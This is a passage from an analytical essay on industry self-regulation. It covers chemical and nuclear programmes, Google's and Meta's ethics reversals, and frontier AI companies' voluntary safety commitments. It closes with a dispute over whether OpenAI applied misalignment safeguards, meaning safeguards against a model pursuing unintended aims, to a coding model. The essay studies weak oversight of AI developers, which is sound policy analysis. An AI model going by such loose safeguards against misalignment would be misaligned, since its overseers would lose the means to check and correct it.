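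Companies that mostly act to protect their names may still be reliable. The reputational motive can outlast a chief executive, because a successor who cares nothing for the customers still stands to lose their trade. Moral commitment may leave with the person who holds it, as it did at the paint manufacturer whose new chief executive removed the founder's filters. Customers might therefore do better to rely on the brand. But a reputational motive depends on the audience. It never did much for people whom the audience ignored, and it changed quickly when customers and politicians turned against diversity programmes. Which motive is steadier depends on whether managers or public opinion are more likely to change.

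Selfish companies can have a good reason to police one another. Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry often bears the cost when one member fails to regulate itself. Suppose that each of ten equal companies could save 10 by dumping waste, and that each dumping causes a scandal that costs the industry 40, or 4 per company. A company that dumps gains 6, so it has no financial reason to stop itself, but the industry as a whole loses 30. All ten would be better off under a rule that fined dumpers more than 6.

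Self-regulation still requires that companies have the power to enforce it and that a scandal is likely. An industry can also avoid the damage from a scandal without changing its conduct. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compares chemical companies with fishermen who share a fishing ground. Overfishing directly harms the fishermen, so their union has to protect the fish. Pollution harms chemical companies only through their shared reputation, which their association can protect by influencing public opinion without reducing pollution.

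Finally, even if the conclusion is true, government regulation might do no better. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, which economists call regulatory capture. Officials may hope for jobs in the industry, and they usually know less about it than the companies do. American law on toxic substances, for example, relied on DuPont to report what it knew about C8. But an industry that can capture a government agency is unlikely to find its own trade association harder to control, and the agency at least answers to courts and elected politicians. In practice, self-regulation and government regulation are usually combined, as they were in quite different ways in the American chemical and nuclear industries.

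### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American opinion of the chemical industry was already falling, and the share of people with a favourable view dropped from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another. In October 1989 the industry's trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created the Responsible Care programme and made it a condition of membership. Jennifer Nash finds that trade associations impose codes like this one mainly in industries that the public and government distrust.

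Responsible Care consisted of ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices, covering plant safety, waste, emergency plans and other matters. The codes prescribed activities but let each company choose its own targets. King and Lenox note that a company could satisfy the demand for "ongoing reduction of wastes" by using less paper in its offices. Every year each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the assessment and sent it to the association. The association could expel a persistent offender but had never done so, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." Competition law also limits the penalties that rival companies may agree to impose on one another.

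#### Members and non-members

King and Lenox tested the programme with the Toxic Release Inventory, a public register in which American factories report their emissions of listed chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated the normal emissions for a plant of each size and branch of the industry, and scored each plant by how far its emissions differed from that estimate.

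The 130 companies that belonged to Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, in 1990 were larger and better known than other chemical companies. They were also dirtier, because they worked in dirtier branches of the industry and emitted more than other companies in the same branch. Between 1990 and 1996, members improved more slowly than non-members when their emissions were measured against those of comparable plants. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, in large part because few companies joined or left during those years. They are confident that the programme did not speed up its members' improvement, but more cautious about whether it slowed it down.

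The industry's total emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have helped outsiders more than members by drawing critics' attention to the companies that had not joined. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

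King and Lenox give DuPont as an example of a company with so much at stake in the chemical industry's reputation that it would benefit from joining Responsible Care even if other companies did nothing. In 1991, the program's second year, DuPont was still putting off its study of C8. Factories did not have to report C8, so the emissions data did not include it.

#### What membership itself did

Simply comparing members of Responsible Care with non-members cannot show whether the program affected its members, because the companies that joined were already different. Dirtier companies might join to learn from cleaner ones, or because they needed a better reputation more. To address this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying.

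The researchers used the fact that a company joins Responsible Care for all its plants at once. In an example from their earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Dow Chemical comes under pressure over a plant in New Jersey, which makes membership more attractive to the company. When Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana enters the programme too, although nothing has changed there. If such plants then pollute more or less than similar plants outside the programme, membership is the likely cause. The method assumes that a clean-up in New Jersey does not make one in Louisiana much cheaper. For the full sample, which includes companies with a single plant, the researchers relied on whether a company had belonged to the industry association before Responsible Care began, and on how common membership was in its part of the industry.

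Across 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by an average of 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. All the plants in the sample were cutting their pollution by about 4% a year, so the increase from membership was equal to roughly four years of reductions.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In the draft, which covered 2,735 plants, members' air pollution per employee was 7% to 9% higher in some versions of the analysis and no different in others. The draft also mentions that members' average pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year in the 1990s, against 2.6% for non-members. The unfavourable verdict on the programme therefore depends on the statistical adjustments, which are reasonable because members started out dirtier and dirtier plants usually have more cheap improvements left to make. A reader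 who distrusts the adjustments can conclude only that neither pair of researchers found an average benefit.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's result is surprising because even a useless code should leave emissions unchanged. King and Lenox had suggested how a code might do harm. Critics can pick out the worst companies when each responds to criticism in its own way, but companies that all follow the same code look alike from outside. A careless company can also point to its membership after an accident as evidence that it followed accepted practice. Membership therefore acts as insurance, which gives the company less reason to spend money on clean-up.

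Responsible Care seems to have worked better on accidents than on pollution. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimate that accidents in the American chemical industry cost $3 billion to $5 billion a year, and their related published work found that Responsible Care reduced accidents. A company has a more direct interest in preventing an explosion, which wrecks its own plant and kills its own workers, than a slow solvent leak, which is usually breathed by strangers. The programme's workshops and shared advice may have helped companies that already wanted to improve.

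### After outside certification

The industry responded to criticism. In *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002), an industry representative said that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included outside verification. From 2005 the association required every member to obtain certification from an independent auditor.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members with other chemical plants before and after this change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. On average, certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made a similar comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants over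 the same years and also found no significant effect. King is more positive. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he cites a federal report crediting his and Lenox's research with helping Responsible Care achieve its promise.

An auditor can certify that a company has a management system, with targets, records and a responsible manager, while the plant emits as much as before. If the rules set no emissions limit, even an honest and thorough auditor has none to enforce. It is also possible that certification helped a little and the studies were too imprecise to show it. But many people, including Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, had called the lack of outside certification a central weakness of the original programme, and adding it made no measurable difference.

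### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

Part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania in March 1979, and American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations before the end of the year. Its teams, which include experienced staff from other companies' plants, visit every nuclear plant about every two years, watch the operators at work and grade the plant. The institute keeps the grades from the public but discusses them with the industry's chief executives as a group, so each of them learns who runs the worst plants.

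The title of Joseph Rees's history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes the companies' position well. A serious accident at any plant could have led politicians to close them all. American law also makes every reactor owner contribute to compensation if the damages from an accident exceed the plant's own insurance. In the example of the ten companies, one company's breach would then cost each of the others far more than 4. The companies also insure their plants through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which considers the institute's grades when it sets premiums, so a company pays more to insure a badly run plant even if the plant has never had an accident.

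The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors and can close them, stands behind the institute. King and Lenox report that the institute had twice disclosed its assessment of a plant to the commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Rees describes the commission as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute's inspectors do not need to make threats, because every chief executive knows what the commission could do with their findings.

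According to Rees, the institute greatly reduced the risk of accidents. It is hard to check how much of the improvement it caused, because every company with a reactor joined at about the same time, leaving no non-members to compare, and the commission tightened its own rules after the same accident. The nuclear companies managed to police themselves, but under unusually favourable conditions. There were few of them, and government regulation limited competition between them, so a company that spent more on safety did not lose its customers to a cheaper rival. A breach was also unusually likely to ruin the company that committed it.

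### When promises of self-policing hold

Research on individual plants gives some idea of how much the regulator mattered, which two industries alone cannot show. Since the 1990s the EPA has reduced penalties for companies that look for their own violations, report them and correct them. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines which industrial plants kept their promises to do this under the Clean Air Act. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators heavily inspected them and their competitors, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment.

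These findings seem to conflict, since inspection is itself a kind of threat. One plausible explanation is that a company that volunteers is more likely to mean its promise, whereas a company that signs while facing prosecution mainly wants to avoid it. Threats may also weaken a company's own sense of obligation, much as payment can make people less willing to do good. Under either explanation, moral commitment seems to be part of why companies keep their promises, though heavy inspection makes them more likely to do so.

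Short and Toffel also found that plants with a poor record were significantly less likely to keep their promises. They concluded that self-regulation can draw on companies' sense of what is right but cannot replace deterrent enforcement. Neil Gunningham had similarly argued in the Criminology Research Council's *Policing pollution*, a study of Responsible Care, that voluntary compliance by the majority may depend on coercing the minority who would otherwise free-ride. A government that reduces inspections for every company that signs a code will therefore also reduce them for the companies least likely to keep to it.

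### How self-regulation can forestall law

A code can change what legislators do even if it barely changes how companies behave. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled this in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). In their model, companies first decide how much to clean up voluntarily. Citizens then decide whether to organise and press for a law, which takes time and money. If they do, the government sets a standard, and both sides try to influence it.

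Suppose a law would be worth 30 to a river's neighbours and campaigning for it would cost them 12, leaving them with 18. If the companies voluntarily do a clean-up worth 19, the law would add only 11, which is less than the campaign would cost, so the neighbours don't campaign. The river is dirtier than it would have been under the law, but the neighbours are slightly better off than if they had campaigned and won, and the companies avoid the stricter standard and the cost of opposing it.

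The companies clean up only because the neighbours might organise. If a campaign cost 30 or more, the companies would have no reason to clean up the river. Maxwell and his co-authors found some support for this in data on American toxic emissions, which fell more where conservation groups had more members. A company that regulates itself for this reason has an instrumental motive, and its standard is likely to slip once the political threat passes, whereas a law stays in force until it is repealed.

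The neighbours also need to know what the clean-up is worth. If the companies' code appears to be worth 19 but delivers only 5, the neighbours still stay at home, and get 5 instead of the 18 they could have had. The evidence on Responsible Care suggests this can happen, since its members had a code that looked demanding, yet they improved no faster than other companies.

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments on how voluntary industry codes affect support for environmental laws among voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. That reaction is sensible if participation means better conduct, but it also gives an industry a reason to recruit all its members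 to a code that requires little of them. The experiments measured preferences in an artificial situation, and the effect might be smaller in a real dispute, where campaigners would attack the code.

A voluntary code can also delay a law without preventing it. In a later model, *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (2017), Georgy Egorov and Bård Harstad show that the possibility of self-regulation saves the government administrative costs but leads to delays. Whether the saving is worth the delay depends on how much harm builds up in the meantime, and with a chemical as persistent as C8, a ten-year delay does lasting damage.

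Attempts to pre-empt regulation suggest another test of motive. A company that sincerely keeps a costly standard should usually welcome a law that holds its rivals to the same standard, since it already bears a cost that they avoid. If it lobbies against such a law, it may have a fair complaint about paperwork or drafting, but it may also want to keep the freedom to drop the standard later.

### Conditions for success

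The nuclear institute had nearly everything that Responsible Care lacked, so the two cases cannot show which of its advantages mattered most. King's own list of what effective programmes share is short: backing from a government or campaign group that can punish, impartial checks, and a forum where members can revise the rules. With the evidence from plants and from certification added, the conditions to look for in a technology industry's own rules are these:

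- A failure at one company would do serious damage to the others, and they are few enough to watch one another.
- Every company that could cause the harm takes part, and leaving would cost it something it needs, such as insurance.
- The rules set results that an outsider can measure, as well as procedures to follow.
- The inspectors understand the technology, can see what they ask to see, and do not lose income when they report a failure.
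- Someone outside the industry can impose a penalty larger than the gain from a breach.
- Government inspectors keep watching the companies that have signed, above all those with poor records.
- A company can pay for the standard without losing its market to a rival that ignores it.
- The members can revise the rules as the technology changes.

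## Ethics principles and ethics teams at technology companies

At first, each technology company wrote its own ethics principles for artificial intelligence and hired its own staff to apply them, rather than joining others to set up an industry body with inspectors to regulate it. Each company could therefore rewrite its principles and dismiss the staff.

Critics often call such efforts ethics washing, which means trying to gain trust or avoid regulation by making ethical claims that a company's conduct does not match. A company that sells surveillance software and never mentions ethics may be doing wrong, but it is not ethics washing, because it has made no claim. Because purpose is the hardest part of this definition to prove, Justin Biddle, a philosopher at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and his colleagues John Nelson and Olajide Olugbade (2025) leave it out. They define ethics washing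 as signaling a commitment to ethics without acting in ways that sufficiently match it. Outsiders can check for this mismatch, but the definition also covers a sincere company whose policy failed through decoupling, so meeting it does not establish a company's motive.

The legal scholar Elettra Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, accepts that ethics washing is on the rise but thinks it has provoked an opposite mistake, which she calls ethics bashing. Critics who make this mistake reduce ethics to ethics boards and corporate self-governance schemes, then dismiss it along with them. In everyday argument, this becomes the claim that all corporate ethics work is pretence. Bietti does not defend self-regulation. She sees moral philosophy as a way to judge competing policies, including self-regulation, so critics who dismiss it lose a method they need.

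Critics who dismiss all such work also overlook people like the labour campaigner at the clothing retailer, who may change what the company does even if it hired her to improve its image.

### Google and the military

Google made unusually specific promises about AI and later dropped some of them. In 2017 it agreed to supply AI for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage. In April 2018 thousands of employees petitioned the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work, and dozens resigned the following month (Kelleher, 2018, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*). More than 4,000 employees eventually signed, according to Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments*. Google said it would not renew the contract, and on 7 June it published its AI Principles.

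Google called its AI principles "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". They set seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias, and ruled out four kinds of AI, including surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms and weapons whose main purpose is to injure people. Google said it would continue to work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training and recruitment.

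The staff's protest explains the timing. Google depended on its engineers and could not easily replace them, while Maven was a small contract, reportedly worth $9 million at first, though managers hoped it would lead to much more. The protesters had moral reasons, but the company may have acted only because it feared losing them. Google's withdrawal in October 2018 from the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion is some evidence of conviction, since it withdrew partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit its principles. But it also lacked some of the required government certifications, so it might not have won the contract anyway and may have given up little by withdrawing.

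On 26 March 2019 Google announced an outside council to advise it on questions under its AI principles, such as facial recognition. Employees and critics objected to some of the members, especially the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Google dissolved the council after nine days, plainly because of public pressure, and this removed a possible check on the company. A company that badly wanted outside advice would probably have appointed other members, but Google gave up little by ending the council. Its members were unpaid, were due to meet four times a year, and could make only non-binding recommendations.

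Google was less responsive to protest over its treatment of its own ethics researchers. Timnit Gebru, who led its ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, lost her job in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Managers wanted her to withdraw the paper or take Google employees' names off it. She set conditions for staying, and Google replied that it accepted her resignation, but she said she had been fired. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant research. More than a thousand colleagues signed a protest, but Google did not reinstate her. In February 2021 it dismissed Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company.

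Google would probably have backed down if it had cared only about its public image. A commercial motive fits better, since the paper criticised a technology that was becoming central to Google's products. Managers may instead have simply wanted control over what their staff published. In either case, Google had promised to let ethics govern its research, and it removed both leaders of the team that studied ethics.

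#### Dropping the weapons pledge

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced its principles with three broad tenets: bold innovation, responsible development and collaborative progress. The new version dropped the commitments on weapons and surveillance (Fortune, 2025). Google gave several reasons in *Responsible AI*, the blog post that announced the change. It said that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and that governments and standards bodies had published frameworks companies could follow. It also thought democracies should win the global competition for leadership in AI, and it wanted to work with governments that shared its values to support national security. Google said it would still follow widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and would check that benefits substantially outweighed risks.

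The privacy campaign group EPIC objects in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) that the new wording of Google's principles is vague enough to allow military weapons and surveillance. If a company bans building weapons, employees can object to a clear violation, but if it only weighs a weapon's benefits against its risks, managers can nearly always decide in their own favour.

A sincere person could have changed their mind for the reasons Google gave. Someone who thinks elected governments should decide how to defend a country, and who fears that authoritarian states will build AI weapons first, might come to see the old pledge as a mistake. But Google never mentions the weapons pledge in its post, let alone explains what was wrong with it. The company also dropped the whole pledge when it could have kept part of it, such as a ban on weapons that attack without human control.

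The pressures on Google had changed by then. Several rivals had opened their models to military customers during 2024, and Donald Trump had returned to the presidency two weeks before the announcement. Staff had less power than in 2018, since Google had cut 12,000 jobs in 2023 and had fired about 50 people in 2024 after sit-ins against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. One would expect this pattern if pressure had produced the pledge.

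#### The 2026 contract

Google agreed on 27 April 2026 to let the Pentagon use its AI for classified work, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Two months earlier, the Pentagon had moved to blacklist Anthropic for refusing to allow "all lawful uses" of its models. Google's contract reportedly allows "any lawful government purpose". Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* cites a source who said the two sides agreed that the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but that Google cannot veto how the government uses it.

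The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that more than 560 employees published a letter against the deal hours before news of it broke. About seven times as many had signed in 2018, when the workforce was roughly half as large. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (July 2026), Alex Turner describes trying to stop the deal from inside the company's main AI laboratory. He proposed a review body for government contracts and wrote to the laboratory's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who referred him to two policy staff. They had not acted on the proposal by the time Google signed. In 2018 Hassabis and DeepMind had both pledged never to support the development of lethal autonomous weapons. According to Turner, Hassabis maintained that "nothing's changed about our principles", although Hassabis had co-written the post that replaced them.

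In a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026), Google defended the contract as part of its support for national security and said it was proud to be one of many companies supplying such services. Turner's essay presents the losing side of the argument, but the outcome is not in dispute.

Staff could still win smaller concessions. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer, resigned in October over the company's military work and criticised it publicly, despite a lifetime agreement not to disparage Google. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, reports that in early November an executive told British staff that Google would not enforce that clause against people who criticise the company after leaving. This was a much smaller concession than giving up the contract would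 have been.

### Telling a symbolic office from a serious one

Biddle and his colleagues propose a way for outsiders to judge whether a company's ethics office is merely symbolic. They say that it is not if, and only if, it has power, meaning that it can get other people in the company to do what they would not otherwise have done. They borrow a theory of power inside organisations from Hickson and colleagues (1971), which sets three conditions:

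- The office copes with uncertainty for the rest of the company, for example by influencing decisions about products whose effects on the public are hard to predict.
- The company cannot easily replace it, because its staff have knowledge that nobody else there has.
- It is central, which means that its work connects with that of many other departments and that the company would quickly run into trouble if the work stopped.

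An ethics office needs all three to some degree, and its power depends on how far it meets them. To find out, an investigator might ask whether projects need the office's approval, whether it has ever withheld approval, and whether other departments obey it. Biddle and his colleagues argue that a company that advertises its ethics has a duty to answer such questions, and that refusing to answer is some reason to suspect ethics washing. Refusing isn't proof, since a company may keep quiet for other reasons.

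Google's outside council would have failed on centrality, since closing it disrupted nothing. The company's Responsible Innovation team is harder to judge. Its roughly 30 members checked projects against the AI Principles and reportedly carried out more than 500 reviews in 2023, so their work reached many departments. Google's reviews also sometimes led it to turn down work. In 2020, after weeks of internal discussion about the ethics, its cloud division refused a financial company that wanted AI to help decide whom to lend money to.

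The team had much less power over Google's most important product. In March 2023, when Google was hurrying to release its chatbot Bard in response to ChatGPT, two of the team's reviewers recommended against the release. The *New York Times* reported that the team's director, Jen Gennai, removed the recommendation from their assessment and played down the risks. Gennai answered that reviewers were not supposed to decide whether an experiment went ahead, and that she had corrected mistakes and added further risks. Google released Bard that month. In early 2024 it split up the team and moved some members to its trust and safety department, and the team's director left the role. Google said the changes would strengthen the work.

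By these criteria the team was more than symbolic, because it changed some decisions. It better fits Biddle and his colleagues' category of the selectively committed office, whose company follows its principles only when that is convenient. In terms of the decision rule v + xR ≥ c, Google seems to have valued its principles at more than the profit from one cloud customer but less than what it stood to lose by falling behind in chatbots.

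The test measures the ethics office's power, not the company's moral commitment. Biddle and his colleagues expect an ethics office to gain power when customers demand ethical products, when governments threaten penalties, or when influential people, such as investors or engineers who are hard to hire, insist. A company with no moral commitment could respond to any of these pressures by giving its ethics office a real veto, and the public would still benefit.

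### How ethics staff get things done

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) reports on 25 interviews conducted in 2022 by researchers led by Sanna Ali at Stanford University. Twenty-one were with people who worked on responsible AI, mostly as current or former employees of technology companies. The other four interviewees worked in machine learning without that focus.

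Most colleagues were friendly to the ethics staff, but few had to listen to them. Product managers held the power, and the company judged them on launches and on measures such as revenue and monthly users. One former ethics worker said that no vice-president wanted to support a team that got in the way of a launch. Ethics staff often saw a product only after engineers had trained the model, when changes were expensive. Frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships that ethics staff depended on, and one intern had three bosses in three months. A director in charge of largely automated products said that he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team.

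The staff had no authority, so they used persuasion. They worked out who was influential in a product team and made sure that person was in the room when they presented their findings. They looked for sympathetic engineers and sometimes gave up on indifferent teams. One staff member avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help make a better product. Another, at a company that depended on keeping users engaged, had to look for proof that leaving a harmful feature alone would lose the company more money than restricting it, but he never saw strong enough evidence.

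Ali and her colleagues describe a company where individual employees are morally committed but the organisation responds mostly to commercial reasons. An ethics worker there can get a harm fixed if she can show that the fix is profitable or costs little. Otherwise, her success depends on whom she knows. They reject ethics washing as too simple an explanation, because the staff did achieve changes, though inconsistently. A small minority described a firmer process, in which every project began with an impact assessment and a committee had to approve sensitive uses.

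The sample may be unrepresentative. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many declined, some because of confidentiality agreements. Those who agreed may have been unusually frustrated, or unusually free to speak because they had left their companies. But a small check supports their account. The researchers asked ten product managers at large technology companies about responsible AI, and only one of the six who replied had heard of a team working on it at their company.

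#### Whether the teams survived

Several well-known teams have closed since those interviews. Twitter laid off its machine-learning ethics team in November 2022, after Elon Musk bought the company. Microsoft closed its Ethics and Society team in March 2023 but kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, which sets company-wide rules. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team later that year and moved most of its members to generative AI. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) is an interview study across eight companies. Because ethics teams were so precarious, it recruited people who had left such jobs in the previous three years as well as people still in them.

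Ethics work has continued at technology companies even though many of their ethics teams no longer exist. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who build AI in companies, published between 2019 and August 2025. In the early studies, people tested models for bias because they cared about it or because a scandal had broken. Since 2023 researchers have found more specialised posts, regular testing and internal audits, and in some companies good documentation counts towards an employee's performance targets. But more than 120 of the studies also report that companies give this work lower priority than other AI development. Ethics staff remain few and often have little job security.

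Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft, which sells AI, though their findings are unflattering to the industry. The main weakness is in the studies available to them. Most relied on interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so they record what staff say about their work, not whether products became less harmful. They also do not count how many teams closed, and researchers who interview people in such jobs may miss those who have lost them.

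Deng and colleagues also collected the arguments that persuade managers to support ethics work: it takes little effort, it protects long-term profit and reputation, customers want it, and the law requires it or soon will. All four are instrumental. Some of the studies warn that arguments from profit tend to produce superficial compliance, with companies applying ethical practices only where these suit the business. Regulation supports ethics work more reliably, because managers who don't care about fairness still have to obey the law.

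### Meta and its fact-checkers

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, made a similar reversal on misinformation. In December 2016, after heavy criticism over false stories during the American presidential election, it began paying independent organisations to check posts. It attached warnings to posts they judged false and showed those posts to fewer people. On 7 January 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that Meta would end the programme in the United States and replace it with Community Notes, which are corrections written by users that appear only if people who usually disagree find them helpful. Meta also loosened its rules on what users could say about subjects such as immigration and gender.

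Zuckerberg said the fact-checkers had been too politically biased and had destroyed more trust than they created. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote that the company had come to restrict too much legitimate political debate. He estimated that one or two of every ten posts it removed might have been taken down by mistake.

No study has isolated the effect of ending Meta's fact-checking programme, but Cameron Martel and David Rand have tested fact-checkers' warnings in experiments with more than 14,000 Americans. The warnings reduced belief in false posts by about 28% and sharing by about 25%. The effect was smaller, but still present, among people who distrusted fact-checkers. Published Community Notes can also limit the spread of false posts, but notes often go unpublished. In September 2025 Meta said it had published about 900 of the roughly 15,000 notes that contributors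 had written, or 6%.

Meta's own figures for the first quarter of 2025 support part of its defence, showing that enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by about half. But bullying and harassment rose slightly on Facebook, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%, and violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. These figures reflect the looser rules and enforcement but not the end of the American fact-checking programme, which came in April.

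There were obvious political reasons for the change. Trump had threatened in 2024 to imprison Zuckerberg if he interfered in the election, and Meta made the announcement two weeks before the inauguration. When a reporter asked Trump whether Meta was responding to his threats, he answered "probably". But Zuckerberg had argued in a 2019 speech that technology companies should not judge whether politicians are telling the truth, and his company already exempted politicians' posts from fact-checking. He may well have believed what he said in 2025. If he had held that view all along, however, then Meta had adopted the fact-checking programme as a concession to pressure and ended it at about the time the pressure eased.

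When Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States, it kept the programme in other countries. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to reduce the risks they pose to elections and public debate, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Meta would therefore have had a reason to keep paying fact-checkers there even if it thought they were biased everywhere.

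## Voluntary safety commitments by frontier AI companies

The United States has no federal law like the Digital Services Act for frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023 these companies have instead made voluntary public commitments, some on their own and others in agreement with governments. Many of these commitments concern dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, which could harm people who have never dealt with the company. The studies of polluters suggest that reputation does little to protect such people.

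### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight promises to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to attack their own models to find dangerous abilities, to share information about risks, to reward outsiders who report weaknesses, and to guard model weights, the learned numbers needed to run a model. They also promised to label AI-generated sound and images, to report publicly on what their models can do, to study AI's possible harms to society, and to use AI to address large problems such as climate change.

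The White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept their promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and answers each one for all 16 companies. Two researchers separately answered all 480 questions and agreed on about 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. A company earned a point only if it had itself published enough evidence by the end of 2024, so the researchers ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis.

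The average score was about 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, then Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's trade association, had the six highest scores and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

Companies scored lowest on guarding model weights, with an average of 17% and zeros for 11 of the 16. This may be the promise that matters most to outsiders, because a thief who copies a model's weights can run it without any of the developer's safeguards. But a zero shows only that a company disclosed nothing, not that it broke its promise. A company may guard its weights well and keep quiet because describing its security could help attackers. Some of the 11 also develop few models of their own and have little to guard. The commitment on public reporting was the only one in which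 the companies promised to publish information.

The answers to single questions show which kinds of evidence companies were readiest to publish:

| What the company's own publications had to show | Companies that did so, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| It reports what its model can do | 16 |
| It belongs to a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| It reports what its model should not be used for | 15 |
| It shares information with other companies | 9 |
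| It shares non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Its trust and safety team has real resources or authority | 2 |
| It has a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| It supports efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Wang and colleagues note that companies have a clear market incentive to report what their models can do, because that is how they sell them. Joining a forum requires little of a company. Few companies published evidence that the people in charge of safety had power inside the company, which is the test Biddle and his colleagues proposed for telling a serious ethics office from a symbolic one. OpenAI, the highest scorer overall, earned no point on this measure.

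The researchers counted only what companies disclosed, so a good score measures the good conduct that already helps a company's reputation. ESG ratings had the same weakness. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety charities, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting abuse. The average of 92% for labelling AI-generated content is also inflated, because companies that make no sound or images received the points automatically. The average was 84% among the eight companies that do make them.

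The scores also do not show that the commitments changed anything. The companies that signed first scored higher (69%, against 45% for the September group), and the researchers think this is because those companies' usual business practices already fitted the commitments better. The researchers recommend that future commitments set precise goals, vary with what each company does, and require signatories to publish evidence, for example in a report six months later.

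### When a safety policy meets a release date

The leading companies have also written their own safety frameworks. Each company names the abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as skill at hacking. It tests its models for these abilities and promises certain safeguards if a model crosses a threshold. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the major American developers promised world leaders to follow their frameworks.

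A company gives up little by following its safety framework until a model that is ready for sale crosses one of the framework's thresholds. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, looks for such cases. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several from 2025 and early 2026.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. It was the first model the company had classed as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that, under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI wrote at the start of its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but conceded on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It told critics that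 the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant the misalignment safeguards only for models that could also act on their own over long periods. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read the framework and found no ambiguity.

Companies sometimes write unclear rules by accident, so OpenAI's account could be true. But OpenAI also says it has no robust way to test for long-range autonomy. If the safeguards apply only after a model shows an ability that nobody can reliably measure, the company will rarely have to apply them. OpenAI alone decided what its rule meant, and it also had to decide when the model was ready to sell.

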